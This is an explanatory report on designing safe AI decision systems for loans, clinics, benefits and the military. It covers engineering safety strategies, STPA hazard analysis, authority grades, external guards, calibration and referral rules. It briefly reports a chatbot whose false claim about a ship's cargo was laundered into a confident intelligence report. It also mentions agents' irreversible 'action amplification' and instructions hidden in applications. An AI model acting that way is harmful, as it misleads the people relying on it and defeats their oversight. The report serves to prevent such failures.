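# Safety by design for AI systems that make or recommend decisions

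## Decision systems and what safety by design means

A decision system is an AI system that decides a case or makes a recommendation that someone will normally act on. Banks use decision systems to grant or refuse loans, hospitals to read scans, public agencies to check claims, and armed forces to raise alerts and propose targets. Safety by design means engineering such a system and the work around it so that errors are rare and people can see and correct them. Most of the ideas come from older branches of engineering, such as the design of boilers and bridges.

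A decision system may use a scoring formula, an image classifier or a large language model that reads free text. Whichever it uses, the first safety question is who acts last before the decision affects someone.

### Who acts last

Often the system advises and a person acts. AI Consult, for example, runs inside the electronic patient records of Penda Health, a chain of primary-care clinics in Kenya. Its users are clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma who often work without a doctor at hand. As an officer types up a visit, OpenAI's GPT-4o model checks the notes and raises a red alert if something in them looks wrong or harmful. The officer may follow all, part or none of the advice. One officer in Nairobi credits the tool with helping her find an infant's heart defect that she says she would have missed on any other day (Michigan Public, 2026).

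Other systems decide at least some cases alone. DERM, software that assesses images of skin lesions, can do so only when it classes a lesion as benign. NICE, England's health-technology assessor, approved it for conditional use in 2025 (NICE, *AI skin cancer detection system gets green light for conditional NHS use*). If DERM classes a lesion as cancerous or pre-cancerous, a dermatologist reviews the case. If DERM classes it as benign, the patient leaves the urgent pathway with written advice, and a hospital may run this step with or without a professional's check (Building Better Healthcare, *AI skin cancer detection system gets recommended for conditional NHS use*). A site can switch to autonomous use once it is confident in how it runs the tool (NHS England, *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*).

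An agent, software that takes a series of steps towards a goal, can go further and act on its own conclusions. In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which a system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, the system is designed to check the prescription history and ask clinical questions after the patient verifies being in Utah, then send the renewal straight to a pharmacy if it finds no problems. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that in July 2026 human doctors were still reviewing every order, and that 11 members of the state's medical licensing board had asked for a halt. Over the first five months the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the company's own physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside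 Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The sample was small, but a doctor stopped or questioned the other 9%, and nobody would check such renewals once the reviews end.

The form an error takes changes along this line. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call the problem with agents "action amplification", where a small misreading that would have produced a wrong sentence instead alters a record or starts a process that nobody can reverse.

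A system labelled as advisory can still make decisions in practice. *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems* includes fieldwork in an English local authority that used a model to predict which older people were likely to fall. Members of the project team kept reminding one another that the model did not decide anyone's care, because a call-centre worker did that by telephone. But the model's list determined who got a call. The same work also warns of "quasi-automation", where people with too little time or training approve whatever the system recommends.

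### An invented agency, and some vocabulary

This report uses one invented case for its calculations. An agency receives 10,000 applications for emergency grants a month, 8% of them from people who are not eligible. For each application, a decision system estimates p, the probability that the applicant is ineligible, and then approves the application, refuses it or refers it to a reviewer, a person who checks the system's recommendations one by one and may change them. A wrong payment costs 1,000 euros, a wrong refusal 2,000 and a review 20.

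The number p is a probability score. It leads to a decision only once the agency picks a threshold, a value of p above which an action follows, such as flagging the file. A false positive is then an eligible applicant who is flagged, and a false negative is an ineligible applicant who is not. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other.

The share of flags that are wrong depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all applications that are ineligible, here 8%. Suppose the screen catches 90% of the ineligible applications and wrongly flags 5% of the eligible ones. It then catches 720 of the 800 ineligible applications and misses 80. It also flags 460 of the 9,200 eligible ones, because there are so many of them. Of the 1,180 flags in total, 460, or 39%, are for people who should get the money. If the base rate dropped to 4% and the screen's error rates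 stayed the same, 57% of its flags would be wrong. Low base rates are common in practice. For example, according to NICE, 6% of urgent skin-cancer referrals in the UK turn out to be cancer.

Three more terms concern how far people can trust the score. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so about 80% of applications with p = 0.8 should prove ineligible. A screen can rank applications correctly by likelihood of ineligibility and still be badly calibrated. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases developers used to build or test a system and the cases it now processes, as when a flood brings in applicants who have lost their papers. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept automated output without enough scrutiny, so a reviewer's signature may not show that the reviewer checked the case properly.

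### Four strategies from safety engineering

Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, collected 24 principles from the safety engineering literature and sorted them into four categories: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, worked out what each category could mean for models that learn from data.

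Both works rely on a distinction between risk and uncertainty. Under risk, the engineer knows the probabilities and can calculate an expected loss, whereas under uncertainty the probabilities are unknown or only partly known. Varshney defines safety as the reduction of both for outcomes bad enough to count as harm, so a news site that puts the wrong story on top has no safety problem. Ordinary machine learning deals with risk by minimising the average error on past examples, but it does little about cases those examples did not cover. Limited data leaves some uncertainty about DERM, whose results for patients with black or brown skin look similar to the rest so far but come from fewer cases. NHS England therefore recommends a second reader for these cases while evidence comes in.

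Inherently safe design removes the hazard instead of controlling it. An airship without hydrogen needs no device to stop hydrogen from igniting. For machine learning, Varshney proposes using models that people can interpret and excluding features with no causal link to the outcome, even if this somewhat lowers measured accuracy. If past ineligible applications to the grants agency happened to arrive mostly at night, the model should not use the hour of arrival. The agency can also take the blunter step of not letting the system refuse anyone, which eliminates automatic wrong refusals.

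Safety reserves keep a margin. A bridge with a safety factor of 2 can carry twice the greatest load it will meet. Varshney's version replaces load with error. Let θ stand for whatever the designer does not know about future cases, R(h, θ) for the expected loss of model h under θ, and R*(θ) for the loss of the best model that someone who knew θ could have chosen. The designer then picks h to keep the worst gap small:

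max over θ of [ R(h, θ) − R*(θ) ]

That protects against a bad month but performs slightly worse in an average one. A cruder safety margin needs no optimisation. If an agency can tolerate 160 wrong payments a month and wants a safety factor of 2, it would accept a screen that misses at most 80, so the screen above just qualifies.

Safe fail means that a breakdown leaves things in a harmless state. A fuse works this way, as does the dead man's switch that stops a train when the driver falls asleep. The nearest equivalent in machine learning is the reject option, where the model gives no prediction and a person takes the case. Models usually decline when a case lies close to the threshold, but Varshney warns that distance from the threshold means very little for a case unlike anything in the training data, so rare combinations of features should go to a person whatever the score. People need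 time to decide, however, and Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) point out in *On the Safety of Machine Learning* that decisions made in milliseconds need something like the dead man's switch, an automatic stop that leaves matters in reasonable order.

Procedural safeguards are all those outside the core of the machine, such as audits, training, posted warnings, inspections and incident reports. Hansson's encyclopedia entry *Safety Engineering* includes among them ordinary workers' authority to halt a process they think is acutely dangerous.

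Doctronic's pilot combines several of these. It excludes pain drugs, ADHD drugs and injectables (removal), passes uncertain cases to physicians (safe fail), and has doctors check the early output (procedure). Becker's Hospital Review puts the quota for that check at 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, while Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) puts it at the first 250 patients. With about 190 drugs in the pilot, a quota for each class is a much stronger safeguard than a single quota of 250 patients.

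### Why removal comes first

Engineers rank these strategies in order of preference. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, puts removing hazards first. For example, using fireproof material is better than keeping flammable material at a low temperature. The US military's system-safety standard has a similar order with different middle steps. AcqNotes' *Element 4 Identify and Document Risk Mitigation Measures* lists its steps "in order of decreasing effectiveness", from elimination down to procedures and training. Elimination ranks first because a hazard that no longer exists cannot cause harm, whereas an active safeguard works only if one mechanism detects the problem and another corrects it. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe both mechanisms as less reliable. Procedures depend on people, who make mistakes and change jobs. Without a waiver, the military standard forbids using written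 warnings as the only protection against the two most serious classes of hazard, according to AcqNotes' *System Safety Precedence*.

Developers of AI systems are tempted to work in the opposite order, because the cheapest measure is usually to put a person at the end of the process and tell them to be careful. Under the military standard, a line below the output saying that it may contain errors is a written warning, which belongs at the bottom of the list.

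The later measures are still necessary. The Titanic had a hull with watertight compartments, so its owners thought lifeboats for about half the people on board were enough. Hansson imagines a modern shipbuilder with a calculation showing that lifeboats are a waste of money, and advises the engineer to fit them anyway because the calculation may be wrong.

*Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied Varshney's four strategies to machine learning in self-driving cars, judged inherently safe AI to be far off, and concentrated on margins and safe failure. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, go further and argue that traditional safety engineering does not apply to learning systems that act with growing autonomy in open environments, because too many sources of uncertainty are intertwined. Their running example is automatic emergency braking, and a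 grants office is a more predictable setting than a motorway, but their concern about uncertainty still applies to the model itself. Nobody can read a large language model like a short list of rules. Varshney and Alemzadeh also reject the usual substitute, an explanation produced afterwards, because it is not the rule that made the prediction. For such models, removing a hazard mostly has to mean limiting what the system may do.

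### Safety as a property of the whole arrangement

System safety, a field that developed around software in dangerous machinery, starts from the model's surroundings. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies to AI seven lessons from the engineer Nancy Leveson, the field's best-known figure. The first is that "high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety." Leveson defines a hazard as a state of the system that, together with the worst surrounding conditions, will lead to a loss. For the grants agency, one hazard is an eligible household being refused with no further review, which inspecting the model alone would not reveal.

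The table illustrates this with the agency's own figures. The screen produces the same 720 correct flags and 460 wrong ones throughout, and only what people do with a flag changes.

| What the agency does | Wrong refusals | Wrong payments | Reviews | Monthly cost (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays everyone, no screen | 0 | 800 | 0 | 800,000 |
| Refuses every flagged application | 460 | 80 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
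| Reviews every flag, reviewers always right | 0 | 80 | 1,180 | 103,600 |
| Reviews every flag, reviewers confirm them all | 460 | 80 | 1,180 | 1,023,600 |

Automatic refusal based on this screen is worse than having no screen. Careful review cuts the cost by almost nine-tenths, while reviewers who confirm everything make the result slightly worse than having no reviewers. Real reviewers fall somewhere between the last two rows. A better model would lower the cost in every row that uses one, so considering the whole system is no reason to neglect the model. But the agency cannot tell which row it is in from accuracy figures alone.

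Dobbe's cases show the same thing with real losses. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. US investigators found that the designers had not built the system to recognise that kind of crossing traffic, and that the design let the driver disengage for long periods. In the Netherlands, authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare-benefit fraud, in a process that included a risk classification system. Dobbe argues that this happened because nobody had treated the effect of a wrong accusation on a family as part of what the system was controlling.

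These are reconstructions after the fact, in which investigators tend to find what their theories lead them to look for. The Kenyan tool has been tested more strictly. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed more than 9,000 patients for 14 days. Experts judged the advice in 92% of 1,000 red alerts to be safe and appropriate. The officers followed it fully in 19.5% of those cases and partly in another 57.3%. Treatment failure, the outcome that mattered most, occurred in 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without, and the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment.

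Weak uptake is probably part of the explanation, but may not be all of it. Treatment failure was rarer than the researchers had expected, the clinics already had a high standard of care, and the adjusted estimate is compatible with a modest benefit. An earlier study in the same clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom and colleagues, 2025), did find fewer diagnostic and treatment errors. It reports that this result required a tool that fitted the clinical workflow and an active effort to get clinicians to use it.

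Leveson's framework sets four conditions for whoever controls a process, whether person or machine. The controller needs a goal that includes the safety limits, a way to change the state of the process, a way to find out what that state is, and a working model of the process. The grants agency easily meets the second condition, since it can pay or refuse. The third is harder to meet. A later audit can uncover a payment to an ineligible household, but an eligible household that the agency turned away leaves no trace in the accounts unless it appeals.

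## Finding the hazards and limiting what the system may decide

Before an agency switches a system on, it can use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to look for gaps such as having no way to see which households were wrongly refused. Otherwise, it may learn of them from a scandal. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed STPA from Leveson's work on accidents. The method assumes that most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems start with unsafe interactions and inadequate control rather than a broken part, as *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) explains.

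*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) summarises the four steps in the STPA handbook. Analysts define losses and hazards, diagram who controls what, list the control actions that could lead to a hazard, and work out why those actions might happen.

### The four steps on the grants example

Losses are outcomes that the people with a stake in the system will not accept. They need not be injuries: *E-LENS* (2025), which uses STPA to check AI systems against ethical requirements, includes losses of fairness, assets and reputation. The grants agency might list these:

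- A household goes without money it has a right to.
- Public money goes to people who have no right to it.
- The agency treats one group of applicants worse than another.

Hazards, in Leveson's sense, are the states that can lead to those losses. For example, an eligible household is refused with no further review, or an application is still undecided when it is too late for the money to help.

The next step is to make a drawing in which control actions run downwards and feedback runs upwards. At the top, a ministry sets the eligibility rules. Below it, a manager sets the threshold for p and hires reviewers. The decision system approves, refuses, refers or asks for missing papers, and the reviewers confirm or change its recommendations. The feedback consists of the accounts, the reviewers' corrections and the applicants' appeals, which are the only feedback the drawing shows from refused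 households.

The third step takes each control action and asks how it could do harm. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which adapts STPA to software built on machine learning, considers actions that are absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, too long or cut short. For the system's own four actions, a shortened version looks like this:

| Control action | Not given | Wrongly given | Too early or too late | Stopped too soon |
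|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Eligible household gets nothing | Ineligible applicant gets paid | Money comes after the emergency | Does not apply |
| Refuse | Ineligible application clogs the queue | Eligible household loses the grant | Refusal goes out before the papers arrive | Does not apply |
| Refer | Strange case gets an automatic decision | Routine cases swamp the reviewers | Reviewer sees the case after the deadline | Does not apply |
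| Ask for papers | System decides on half a file | Household must find papers it lost in a flood | Request goes out on the last day | System closes the file before the applicant's deadline |

Only some of these entries concern the model's accuracy.

The last step is to look for causes, and a wrong refusal may have several. The model may give a high p to people without papers because most past applicants without papers were ineligible. The ministry may have widened the rules on the first of the month while the system still applies the old ones. The family then gets the wrong answer although nothing has malfunctioned, because the software applies the rules it has and the reviewer follows the manual. Or the reviewer may have 59 flagged files to get through that day (1,180 a month over 20 working days) and confirm them without reading them.

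From these causes the agency can write requirements that an engineer can build and an auditor can check:

1. The system can propose a refusal but cannot issue one. The letter goes out only when a named reviewer has entered a reason.
2. If an application is still undecided after five working days, it moves to the front of the reviewers' queue and the manager gets an alert.
3. Each morning the software compares the version of its eligibility rules with the ministry's current version. If they differ, automatic approvals stop and every application goes to a reviewer.

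Anyone can trace each requirement to the unsafe action it is meant to prevent, and then to the loss that action could cause. This helps when somebody proposes, two years later, to drop the morning check because it has never found a problem.

### What STPA has found in AI systems, and what it misses

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied the method to a published sketch of a safety case for an advanced AI system and identified causal factors that less structured analysis may miss. Mylius also noted that the leading AI companies all publish safety frameworks but did not describe in detail any structured way of finding hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, cite similar results for systems closer to everyday decisions. Jatho and colleagues used STPA on a system that monitors drug prescriptions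 and on face recognition in criminal justice, and in both they found hazards in the surrounding organisation that nobody had recognised.

The hazards an analysis misses depend largely on what the analysts leave out of their diagram of the system. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* examined a tool that uses a language model to carry out STPA. Ordinary STPA doesn't cover the tool used to do the analysis. Adding the tool to the diagram revealed new hazards: unlogged model calls, guiding principles that change between runs, and a report emailed with unresolved validation errors. The grants agency would make the same mistake if it left the supplier who updates the model out of its diagram.

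These results are encouraging, but they don't include a measured detection rate, and "may miss" is a weaker finding than a count of the hazards that one team found and another did not. STPA also assigns no probabilities, so the agency cannot use it to learn whether outdated rules or tired reviewers cause more wrong refusals. Mylius recommends using STPA alongside model evaluations and emergency procedures, which seems right.

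The other difficulty is the amount of work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* estimates that a small system with 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. At that rate, eight control actions in the grants office (the system's four, plus two each for the reviewers and the manager) would give 32 unsafe control actions and 128 loss scenarios. That is a few weeks' work for a small team, which would be a lot for a tool that sorts emails. Language models can draft much of the list, but someone still has to check the drafts.

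### How much authority to hand over

A system can hold one of four grades of authority over a decision:

- It advises, and a person decides.
- It acts after a person approves.
- It acts unless a person vetoes the action in time.
- It acts alone.

AI Consult, the Kenyan clinic tool, gives advice. Doctronic's prescription system acted after approval during the period when doctors reviewed every order. DERM can act alone on benign lesions. Each decision has its own grade of autonomy, so one system can have several grades at once.

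Four criteria settle most cases. Reversibility is whether the agency can undo the action, and severity is how much harm a wrong one does before anyone undoes it. Time available matters because approval is worthless if the decision has to come faster than a person can read. Detectability is whether anyone will notice an error, and it deserves more weight than it usually gets. Errors that surface quickly are a source of correction, while errors that stay hidden accumulate. Here are four kinds of grants decision on the scale:

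| Decision | Reversible? | Harm if wrong | Time available | Will the error surface? | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a missing paper | Yes | A short delay | Hours | Yes, the applicant complains | Acts alone |
| Approve a grant at low p | Partly, if the agency can recover the money | 1,000 euros | About a day | Often, in an audit | Acts unless vetoed |
| Freeze a group of linked applications as suspected fraud | Yes, but the lost days count | Many households wait | Hours | Fairly soon | Acts after approval |
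| Refuse a grant | Only if the household appeals | 2,000 euros | Days | Rarely | Advises |

The agency's figures support treating approvals and refusals differently. Reviewing all 8,820 applications that the screen leaves unflagged each month would cost 176,400 euros and could prevent at most 80,000 euros of wrong payments. Reviewing the 1,180 flagged applications costs 23,600 euros and could prevent 920,000 euros of wrong refusals. The agency can do better still by using thresholds on p to decide case by case which applications to refer.

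When an error would be severe and irreversible and a person has no time to think, none of the four grades works well. Emergency braking can act alone because stopping is usually safer than carrying on. If no such safe default exists, it may be sensible not to use the system for that decision.

A system can have more autonomy in practice than its grade allows. If nobody opens the day's list of 441 approvals, a system graded "acts unless vetoed" in effect "acts alone". The same can happen when people approve decisions without checking them. *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* (Keating, 2026) cites reporting by +972 Magazine that Israeli personnel often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system for identifying Hamas targets, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time. For high-risk actions, Kasneci and Kasneci therefore ask for verification through an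 independent channel, not just a confirmation button, so that the check does not rely on the system's own account of the case.

A system should have less authority when its safeguards are no longer adequate for the model it runs on. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) used STPA to derive a constraint that safeguards must always match the capabilities and autonomy of the model in use. If they don't, the organisation has to detect the mismatch and either upgrade the safeguards or restrict the model to what the existing ones can cover. For the grants agency, this means a supplier's new model starts at a lower grade of authority, even if the old one behaved well.

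### Limits outside the model

A grade of authority needs something to enforce it. A language model instructed in its prompt never to approve more than 1,000 euros will comply most of the time, but ordinary code between the model and the bank will reject every larger payment, provided the code is correct and there is no other route to the bank.

Bloomfield and Rushby build a general approach on this difference. They call a system "assured" if there are good reasons to believe that it will do harm very rarely, say no more than once in a million demands. Testing alone cannot justify such a claim, and nobody understands the inside of a learned model well enough to supply the missing evidence. So they place as little trust as possible in the model and surround it with simpler guards, some of which engineers can verify by conventional means. The rival approach tries to make the model itself trustworthy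 through training and examination. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that most real systems will need some of both.

For the grants agency, the guards could take several forms.

Operating limits define which cases the system may handle, for example complete applications, in either of two languages, under the current rules. Ordinary software checks these conditions before a case reaches the system and sends everything else to a reviewer. The limits should also cover the age of data, which can be enforced with a date check, one of the simplest safeguards. Keating writes that outdated data probably led to a US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026 that killed more than 150 people, most of them children, and that questions remain about the part played by Maven, the military's AI command-and-control system.

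Hard rules limit the system's outputs. It may return only "approve", "refer", "propose refusal" or "ask for papers". No bank account may receive two grants in a month.

Caps limit amount and rate. In the worst case, the loss before anyone steps in is

maximum loss = payments allowed per day × amount per payment × days until someone notices

The system normally approves 441 applications a day, so the agency might set a cap of 500. Suppose a fraudster finds wording that gets any application approved and files 5,000 overnight. Without the cap, the agency could lose 5 million euros by lunchtime. With it, the agency loses at most 500,000 euros if staff notice within a day, and 2.5 million if they take five days. Once the cap is reached, genuine applications wait in the same queue as false ones, and this delay is one of the hazards from the first step. The cap therefore needs an alert and someone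 to respond to it.

Separating recommendation from permission means the model proposes an action and a different program authorises it. Kasneci and Kasneci want the model treated as an untrusted source of proposals. They also want a record, for each executed action, of the evidence, the uncertainty at the time and the rule that allowed it. In the grants office, the model would never have access to the password for the payment system. This separation also limits the damage when someone hides instructions in an application.

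### A simple controller in reserve

The guards described so far block an action, but some systems cannot safely stop. A drone with no controller, for example, will fall. The Simplex pattern, from control engineering, pairs two controllers for such systems. A complex controller does the normal work, while a second, simple enough for engineers to verify, can keep the system safe but may not do the job especially well. A monitor selects which controller is in charge based on the system's state.

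The monitor must switch early enough. Let R be the set of states from which the simple controller can still keep things safe. The complex controller may act only if the next state will also lie in R, whatever the surroundings do in the meantime. Take a drone that must not cross a boundary. If it flies at speed v towards the line, takes time t to react and can brake at rate b, it needs a distance of

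d = v × t + v² / (2b)

At 10 metres a second, with a delay of half a second and braking of 4 metres per second squared, the drone needs d = 5 + 12.5 = 17.5 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore trigger braking at least that far before the line.

The simple controller also has to be safe in the place where it takes over. An emergency landing, for example, is a good fallback over a field but not over water. *Building Safer Collectives of Autonomous Robots with Secure Runtime Assurance* (2024), from TII, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, describes a light show with 500 drones in Melbourne in July 2023. After a technical glitch, as many as 440 drones tried to make emergency landings in the Yarra River, and almost 350 were lost.

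The grants agency could use a short rule as its simple controller: pay applicants whom the benefits register already lists as eligible, and send the rest to reviewers. The monitor might switch to this rule when the share of flagged applications, normally about 12%, is outside 8% to 16% for a day. But if the register covers only 60% of applicants, the fallback sends 200 files a day to reviewers who are used to 59, which creates a new hazard unless the agency has extra staff on call.

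### What guards cannot catch

A guard can act only on what it can measure. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a guard on a self-driving car has to know where the other vehicles are, and finding them takes the same kind of AI the guard is meant to control. They suggest reducing the trust placed in such guards by using varied designs, several layers and very narrow operating conditions, which lowers the risk without removing it. Likewise, the rule about bank accounts works only if the office software has read the account number correctly from a scanned form.

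Guards, which people in AI often call guardrails, also let ordinary wrong answers through. If the screen gets worse and misses 160 ineligible applications a month instead of 80, daily approvals rise from 441 to 445, far below the cap, and every payment has a valid amount and account. Each of the 460 wrong flags looks just as normal. Guards work well against extreme and malformed actions but poorly against plausible mistakes. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York noted in early 2025 that discussions of AI risk increasingly turned to guardrails, so this weakness matters when a supplier offers them as the main protection.

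### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN in September 2026, describes a plausible error by a chatbot. That spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military with the chatbot's false claim that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military made plans to intercept the ship.

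According to Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), two of CNN's four sources said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said military aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and found the error. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command queried a chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified signals intelligence to reach its conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard format for an intelligence report, which apparently made them look like any other report. Two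 months before the story broke, Kasneci and Kasneci had described this mechanism as "uncertainty laundering", in which a weakly supported output is turned into a polished document that no longer shows the uncertainty.

CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. It also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, according to Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Keating adds that the report does not make clear exactly how the analyst used the AI or how the error came to light. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. Three Democratic senators asked for inspectors general to investigate, but their letter relied on public reports and referred only to a "potential" AI hallucination. IANS's *Senators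 seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) noted that the material the senators released did not independently establish the failures. The chatbot may have invented the cargo or misread an ambiguous manifest, and these faults would need different fixes.

The barriers in the right-hand column below are therefore an inference from CNN's account. Some may have existed on paper and failed.

| Step | What reportedly happened | Barrier missing or ineffective |
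|---|---|---|
| Question | Analyst asks a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest | An operating limit on using the tool to identify weapons cargo |
| Answer | Chatbot merges public and secret material into one conclusion | A link from each claim to the exact passage behind it, with inference marked as such |
| Report | Analyst uses AI to put the result into the standard format | A label showing AI's role and the remaining doubt |
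| Circulation | The report reaches the wider military | A second analyst's check against the raw intelligence |
| Preparation | Aircraft take off and a boarding team gets ready | Confirmation from an independent source before forces move |
| Last look | Officials examine the underlying intelligence and halt the operation | None: this barrier worked, but very late |

Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that poor officers have always failed to brief colleagues on the uncertainty in their sources. She said AI makes it much easier to be confident and much harder to see where the data came from. A careless analyst without a chatbot might have made the same mistake, but would have had to write the report and might have noticed the gap while writing it.

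The chatbot had the lowest level of authority, since it only advised and people took every action that followed. Caps and hard rules on its output would not have helped either, because a false sentence about cargo is as well formed as a true one. The most useful limit would have been a rule that no single report can authorise a boarding, which could not be undone.

The military arguably did have such a check, because officials looked again and called the operation off. The most important thing missing from the public account is whether that second look was routine or lucky. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the services have no joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes when identifying and selecting targets.

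## Signalling uncertainty and referring cases to a person

The intelligence report on the Chinese ship did not indicate how doubtful its main claim was. A decision system can attach a probability to each case, so that software handles the clear cases and people review the doubtful ones. This works only if the probabilities are roughly accurate. If the grants system estimates a 1% chance of ineligibility for applications that are ineligible 4% of the time, it will pay out money that a short review would have saved.

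### Measuring calibration

To measure calibration, the agency needs past applications whose true eligibility it has established. It groups them by p and compares each group's average p with the share that was really ineligible. A reliability diagram plots the average p on the horizontal axis and the observed share on the vertical axis. If the system is well calibrated, every point lies near the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means that p was too high for that group.

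Suppose the agency does this for one month, with a screen that flags every application with p of 0.2 or more:

| Range of p | Applications | Average p | Really ineligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 8,820 | 0.005 | 80 (0.9%) |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 580 | 0.50 | 240 (41%) |
| Above 0.8 | 600 | 0.95 | 480 (80%) |

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. For N applications in groups b of size n_b, it is

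ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × | average p in b − observed share in b |

Here that gives 0.018, an average gap of under two percentage points, but in the top group, where refusals come from, p is too high by 15 points. ECE weights each group by its size, so the 88% of applications that are easy keep the average low. ECE also depends on where the group boundaries fall, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConfidenceBench*, a test of language models' stated confidence.

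If 8% of applicants are ineligible, a system that gives every applicant p = 0.08 has an ECE of zero but is useless. This flaw shows up in the Brier score, which is the average of (p − y)², where y is 1 for an ineligible application and 0 for an eligible one. Perfect predictions score 0 and the constant 0.08 scores 0.0736, so a useful system has to score below 0.0736. The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true estimate.

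A third measure, AUROC, depends only on the order of the probabilities, not their size. It is the chance that a randomly chosen ineligible application has a higher p than a randomly chosen eligible one. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

All of these measures can be calculated only if the true outcomes are known, but households the agency wrongly refused seldom appear in its records. The agency therefore has to fully investigate a random sample of applications, including some it would otherwise have approved or refused without further review.

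### Repairing it

Temperature scaling corrects overconfidence with a single number, T. It turns p into log-odds, z = ln(p / (1 − p)), divides by T, and converts back:

new p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

A T above 1 pulls every probability towards one half. Engineers choose T using cases the model did not train on, usually by minimising the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability given to the actual outcome. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) found this simple correction surprisingly effective.

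A single temperature, T, would not suit the grants agency very well, because the scores for its top and bottom groups are wrong by different amounts. A T of 2.1 lowers the top group's 0.95 to the correct 0.80, but it also raises the bottom group's 0.005 to 0.07, when the true figure is 0.009.

Isotonic regression is more flexible because it assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of ineligibility. If 400 applications are sorted from lowest to highest score and divided into four blocks of 100, the blocks might contain 2, 7, 5 and 20 ineligible applications. The third block has higher scores than the second but fewer ineligible applications, so the method merges the two and gives both their average, 6%. The resulting probabilities are 2%, 6%, 6% and 20%. The method ideally needs a thousand cases or more, because with few cases it fits chance variation.

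Both repairs make the system's numbers mean what they appear to mean, but neither makes it better at telling eligible from ineligible applicants. The agency will have to repeat the repairs after release as applicants and rules change.

### When to refer: Chow's rule

With calibrated probabilities, the agency can work out which applications to refer to a reviewer. C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gives the general rule of choosing the action with the lowest expected loss, counting referral as one of the actions.

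For an application with probability p of being ineligible, the expected costs in euros are:

- approve: 1,000 × p
- refuse: 2,000 × (1 − p)
- refer: 20, assuming that the reviewer always gets it right

Approval is better than referral when 1,000p < 20, which means p < 0.02. Refusal is better than referral when 2,000(1 − p) < 20, which means p > 0.99. The agency should refer cases where p is between 0.02 and 0.99.

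The referral band is wide because a review costs much less than a mistake. If reviews cost more, the band would narrow around p = 2/3, where approving and refusing have the same expected cost of 667 euros. A review that cost more than that would therefore never be worthwhile.

Suppose that after recalibration the month's 10,000 applications fall out like this:

| p | Applications | Ineligible | Action | Cost (euros) |
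|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.02 | 8,000 | 32 | Approve | 32,000 |
| 0.02 to 0.99 | 1,800 | 569 | Refer | 36,000 |
| Above 0.99 | 200 | 199 | Refuse | 2,000 |

The total is 70,000 euros, against 103,600 when perfect reviewers check every flag from the original screen. The saving comes from 820 applications that the screen used to let through. Reviewers now see 90 files a day instead of 59.

The last row conflicts with the agency's requirement that only a named reviewer can issue a refusal. Keeping that requirement means 200 more reviews a month, which cost 4,000 euros and avoid one wrong refusal that would cost 2,000. The net cost of 2,000 euros a month is cheap protection in case p is wrong, and the agency would struggle to show that p is right for these cases. If it checked 200 of them and found no mistakes, the true error rate could still plausibly be 1.5%. It would need about 300 checks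 without a mistake to be reasonably sure that the rate is below 1%.

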